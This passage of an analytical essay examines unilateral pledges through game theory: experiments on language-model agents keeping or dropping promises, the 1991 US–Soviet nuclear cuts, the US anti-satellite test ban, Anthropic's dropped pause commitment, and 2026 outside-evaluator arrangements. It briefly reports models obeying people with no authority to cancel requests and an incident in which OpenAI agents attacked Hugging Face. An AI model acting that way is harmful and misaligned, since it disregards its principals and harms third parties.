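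Such errors weaken a commitment even if the agent has no wish to cheat. gpt-6-luna carried out only 64 percent of the promises that nobody had cancelled. In Crawford's stag hunt, a hunter needs to be 87.5 percent sure that its partner will hunt stag before doing the same, so it would hunt hare if its partner were only as reliable as gpt-6-luna. If a rival can cancel an agent's promise just by telling it to stop, the rival has little reason to change its own plans because of the promise.

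A one-paragraph policy on who could cancel a request largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong people, but it didn't stop the smaller ones from carrying out cancelled promises. Wei and colleagues also let five of the models keep a written record of their promises. By itself, the record cut the rate at which the smaller Qwen model carried out cancelled promises from 67 to 6 percent, including promises cancelled by Alice's delegates. But without the policy, the models also recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel, and then acted on them.

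The record and the policy worked best together. With both, gpt-6-luna handled 83 percent of the conversations correctly, compared with 49 percent with the policy alone. It still mishandled about one in six, even in a scripted office where it had all the tools it needed to keep its promises and nobody was trying to manipulate it.

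## Unilateral pledges by states and AI companies

In most of the experiments, a broken promise cost someone a few euros or points. A government that believes a rival's pledge to disarm, or an AI company that slows down because a competitor has promised to, risks much more, and usually no court will enforce the pledge. It is fairly easy to see who followed such a pledge, but much harder to tell whether they did so because of it.

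### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-based tactical nuclear weapons (short-range weapons meant for the battlefield) and withdraw those deployed at sea. He also took bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert and stopped work on mobile long-range missiles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*, he indicated he would do all this regardless of the Soviet reaction, but invited the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to take similar steps.

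Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar pledges. The Soviet Union would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range missiles, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed and somewhat expanded these pledges for Russia in January 1992, as Corin, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, recounts.

In a prisoner's dilemma, Bush's unconditional pledge would have given Gorbachev no reason to match it. But Gorbachev probably already wanted these cuts. The National Security Archive (2016), which published declassified records of the episode, found that Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev made years earlier. According to the archive's account, reposted by ohomen171 (2016), Gorbachev had suggested eliminating short-range nuclear weapons as early as 1987. In Moscow, the most controversial part of Bush's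 package was a call to give up land-based missiles with several warheads, which made up a larger share of the Soviet arsenal than of the American one.

Bush also had some idea of how the Soviets would respond before he spoke. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* describes Bush's last-minute calls to other leaders. Gorbachev was cautious but positive, and approved a public statement that Bush was optimistic about the Soviet response.

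The United States gave up less than the list suggests, since the Senate had already voted to stop several of the cancelled programmes to save money. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* says Bush acted partly out of concern that the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal. He could hardly have asked Moscow to collect its scattered weapons while leaving his own in place.

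Even so, Bush kept his word. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* reports that the United States withdrew and destroyed about 2,100 ground-launched weapons. Its stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 in four years. Some of the reduction came from the 1991 START treaty, but most came from Bush's initiatives.

Nobody has equally good figures for the Soviet side because the pledges included no inspections. Corin describes them as politically rather than legally binding, and impossible to verify. American officials later accused Russia of keeping some ground-launched warheads it had promised to eliminate. Russia denied this, and the two governments had no agreed way to settle the dispute.

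*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) recommends unilateral arms cuts when formal negotiations are stuck, because a president can make them without the legislature's approval. That helps explain how the United States and the Soviet Union could act within days. It also means that a later president can reverse some of the cuts just as quickly, for example by putting stored warheads back on ships. Dismantled artillery shells, however, would have to be replaced with new ones.

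Bush's announcement probably influenced Gorbachev's actions, since he replied within eight days to an offer that Washington had resisted making for years. But it seems to have worked by removing an obstacle to something he wanted, so it is much weaker evidence that a unilateral pledge can persuade a rival to give up weapons it would rather keep.

### The promise not to blow up satellites

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile, and the debris endangered the International Space Station. The following April, the United States committed not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up from Earth to hit their target. *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (White House, 2022) states that the United States wanted this to become an international norm. *U.S. Commits to ASAT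 Ban* (Kimball, 2022) reports that the United States was the first spacefaring nation to declare such a ban.

The United States gave up very little by pledging not to conduct destructive anti-satellite (ASAT) missile tests. Secure World Foundation's *SWF Applauds US Policy to Commit not to Conduct Destructive ASAT tests* (2022) says this had been implicit American policy since 2008, when the country last intercepted a satellite with a missile. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) adds that the United States had not stated any intention to field a dedicated weapon of this type since the Cold War. The pledge's wording would still let it test one against an imaginary target in space, as Russia had done before November 2021. SpacePolicyOnline's *UK and South Korea Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests* also notes that such missiles are only one of many ways to attack a satellite.

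The narrow wording makes the pledge easy to check, because a missile that shatters a satellite leaves debris that other countries can track. A ban on developing anti-satellite weapons would have restricted much more, but outsiders would have struggled to tell a forbidden missile from a missile-defence interceptor. The United States used such an interceptor to destroy a satellite in 2008.

Several allies soon made the same pledge, starting with Canada in May 2022 and New Zealand two months later. Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had joined by the end of October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). SpacePolicyOnline's *Three More Countries Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests* puts the total at 13 by spring 2023, after the Netherlands, Austria and Italy joined.

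However, only the United States, Russia (including the Soviet Union), China and India have destroyed a satellite in such a test. Twelve of the 13 countries were therefore promising not to do something they had never done. Russia, China and India were not among the 13.

The United States also took the idea to the UN General Assembly, which in December 2022 adopted a resolution calling on states to make the same commitment. *3 more countries pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests* describes the resolution as passing "overwhelmingly". The vote was 155 to 9. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. The resolution is not binding, so the vote is better evidence of states' opinions than of what the countries with anti-satellite missiles will do.

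The Russian test may explain much of this support. Countries with satellites had just seen why they should object to debris, and the American pledge gave them a convenient way to do so. The Carnegie Endowment sees the pledge as a start on developing norms, but doubts that one country's commitment will slow the militarisation of space. Neither Russia nor China joined the pledge while it was new, though a norm could still have some effect later if either finds that another test would annoy countries whose support it wants.

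### A promise to pause AI training

AI companies have made pledges that are riskier to keep. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central commitment, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Keeping this promise could have put Anthropic at a serious disadvantage, because rivals might have overtaken it during a pause.

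Other leading AI companies published similar policies, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. This is some evidence that the policy influenced them, although publishing a policy is much easier than carrying out a pause.

Obsolete also reported an early sign that the terms could change. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs that a model might need them, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model with third-level protections without fully doing so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

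In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the argument as a collective action problem: the danger depends on what every leading developer does, and if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies might take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." A board member described the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens.

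Anthropic's original promise to pause did not depend on what its rivals did, and the company came to think that they would not pause. This put Anthropic in the position of the cooperating player in a prisoner's dilemma.

The new condition protects Anthropic but gives rivals little reason to slow down. A state helps meet the National Popular Vote compact's condition by making the same commitment as the others, whereas a rival can help meet Anthropic's condition only by falling behind, and would then have to trust Anthropic to wait. Outsiders may also disagree about who is ahead and by how much.

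Dropping the promise may have made later promises harder to believe. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July. Some of these changes may have been improvements, but a policy that a company can rewrite every few weeks binds it little more than a plain announcement would.

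### Letting outsiders watch

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive made a different kind of pledge in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He was worried by how much AI now contributes to building its successors, and by a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

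He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, then coordinate with one another on standards and speed, and that governments eventually do the same across borders. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The evaluators would have "employee-like access" and check whether the company followed its own safety practices. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

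Infobae complains that Anthropic had committed only to being monitored, while any actual slowdown still depended on others. That is accurate, and Amodei himself wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. But monitoring could be a useful first step. If rivals suspect each other of cheating, they have little reason to trust a promise to slow down until somebody can check it, and Amodei presents the evaluators as the way to do that.

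Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed the same day and pledged to give evaluators employee-level access too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is another competitor, replied "Dario is right" but, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes, outlined no specific policy. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

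On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord included more companies but committed them to less, since an external auditor can work without a desk or badge at the company.

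### What the evaluators got

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm it already ran a joint business group with, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for this work directly, and that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against giving the role to firms that had other significant business with the company.

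By mid-October Anthropic had also given access to METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that both Anthropic and OpenAI first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

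OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through their terms. The table compares them with two of Anthropic's arrangements:

| | What the evaluator does | A main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: METR** | Six staff work inside the company with access similar to its own risk teams | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
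| **Anthropic: SecureBio** | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| **OpenAI: Apollo Research** | Six people spend four months studying whether models work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff they can talk to |
| **OpenAI: METR** | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
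| **OpenAI: Transluce** | Spends six weeks checking OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| **OpenAI: Goodfire** | Helps monitor and debug training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Thezvi welcomes these projects but concludes that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them is responsible for checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

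OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers in October. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, staff who fear for their jobs are likely to tell an evaluator less.

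Anthropic came much closer to its pledge, at least with METR. But in December thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company was providing the full access it had promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. The phrase "employee-like access" was vague enough for each company to decide later what it meant.

### Why OpenAI followed

Altman's pledge came within hours of Amodei's and used nearly the same terms, so Amodei's essay almost certainly prompted it. It is less clear why OpenAI later signed its agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as linking them to the White House accord, and thezvi notes that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge. The Hugging Face attack had already damaged OpenAI's reputation, and that same week California sued the company over the attack and dozens of other incidents,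 so OpenAI might have invited evaluators in even if Anthropic had done nothing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. On this account, a rival copies a practice because it wants to hire the same people, whether or not it trusts Anthropic to keep its word.

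This mechanism could work even in a prisoner's dilemma, because it changes the rival's payoffs. Suppose a company loses 1 unit of payoff, in secrecy and staff time, by admitting evaluators. If it would otherwise lose recruits worth 2 to a competitor that admits evaluators, it gains by admitting them too. But it has to match only what recruits can see, so a minimal programme with a good name might be enough. Thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Amodei concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

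### Are these pledges just cheap?

A cynic could say that the speakers promised only what they could easily afford:

| | Would the speaker have done it anyway? | Could others check it? | Who needed to change course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear cuts** | Partly | Only poorly | The Soviet Union, which announced similar cuts |
| **Satellite tests** | Almost certainly | Yes | Russia, China and India, which had not joined by spring 2023 |
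| **Pausing AI training** | Probably not | Only with inside access | Other AI companies, which published policies before Anthropic withdrew the promise |
| **Outside evaluators** | Unclear | Yes, since the evaluators can report what access they have | Other AI companies, of which OpenAI followed in part |

The most demanding promise in the table is the one its author dropped. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to make the less demanding one. It had confidentially filed draft papers for a share listing, and Alberto mentions that Amodei's essay could be read as marketing for the sale, although he himself takes Amodei at his word.

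A pledge that requires little sacrifice can still matter if the other side was willing all along, as Gorbachev seems to have been. It is less useful for working out whether a rival is sincere. Suppose an AI company thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a competitor means to hold back. If all sincere competitors and 80 percent of insincere ones would make a certain pledge, hearing it raises the chance only to 65 percent. If the pledge required so much sacrifice that just 10 percent of insincere competitors would make it, the chance would rise to 94 percent. In Crawford's stag hunt, where a player needs to be 87.5 percent sure, only the second pledge would be enough.

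Anthropic made what looks like a larger sacrifice on 30 November, when it postponed its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei also asked Congress for legislation including speed limits on self-improving AI, which would bind his rivals as well.

News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training. The difference matters to a rival deciding whether to slow down, because a company that delays only the release loses some sales but can keep improving its models in private, whereas one that delays training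 may fall behind.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", but Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have expected Anthropic to lose few customers during the delay or to gain from looking responsible, or they may have been reacting to something else. A rival would learn more if Anthropic kept to a delay after a competitor had released a better model.
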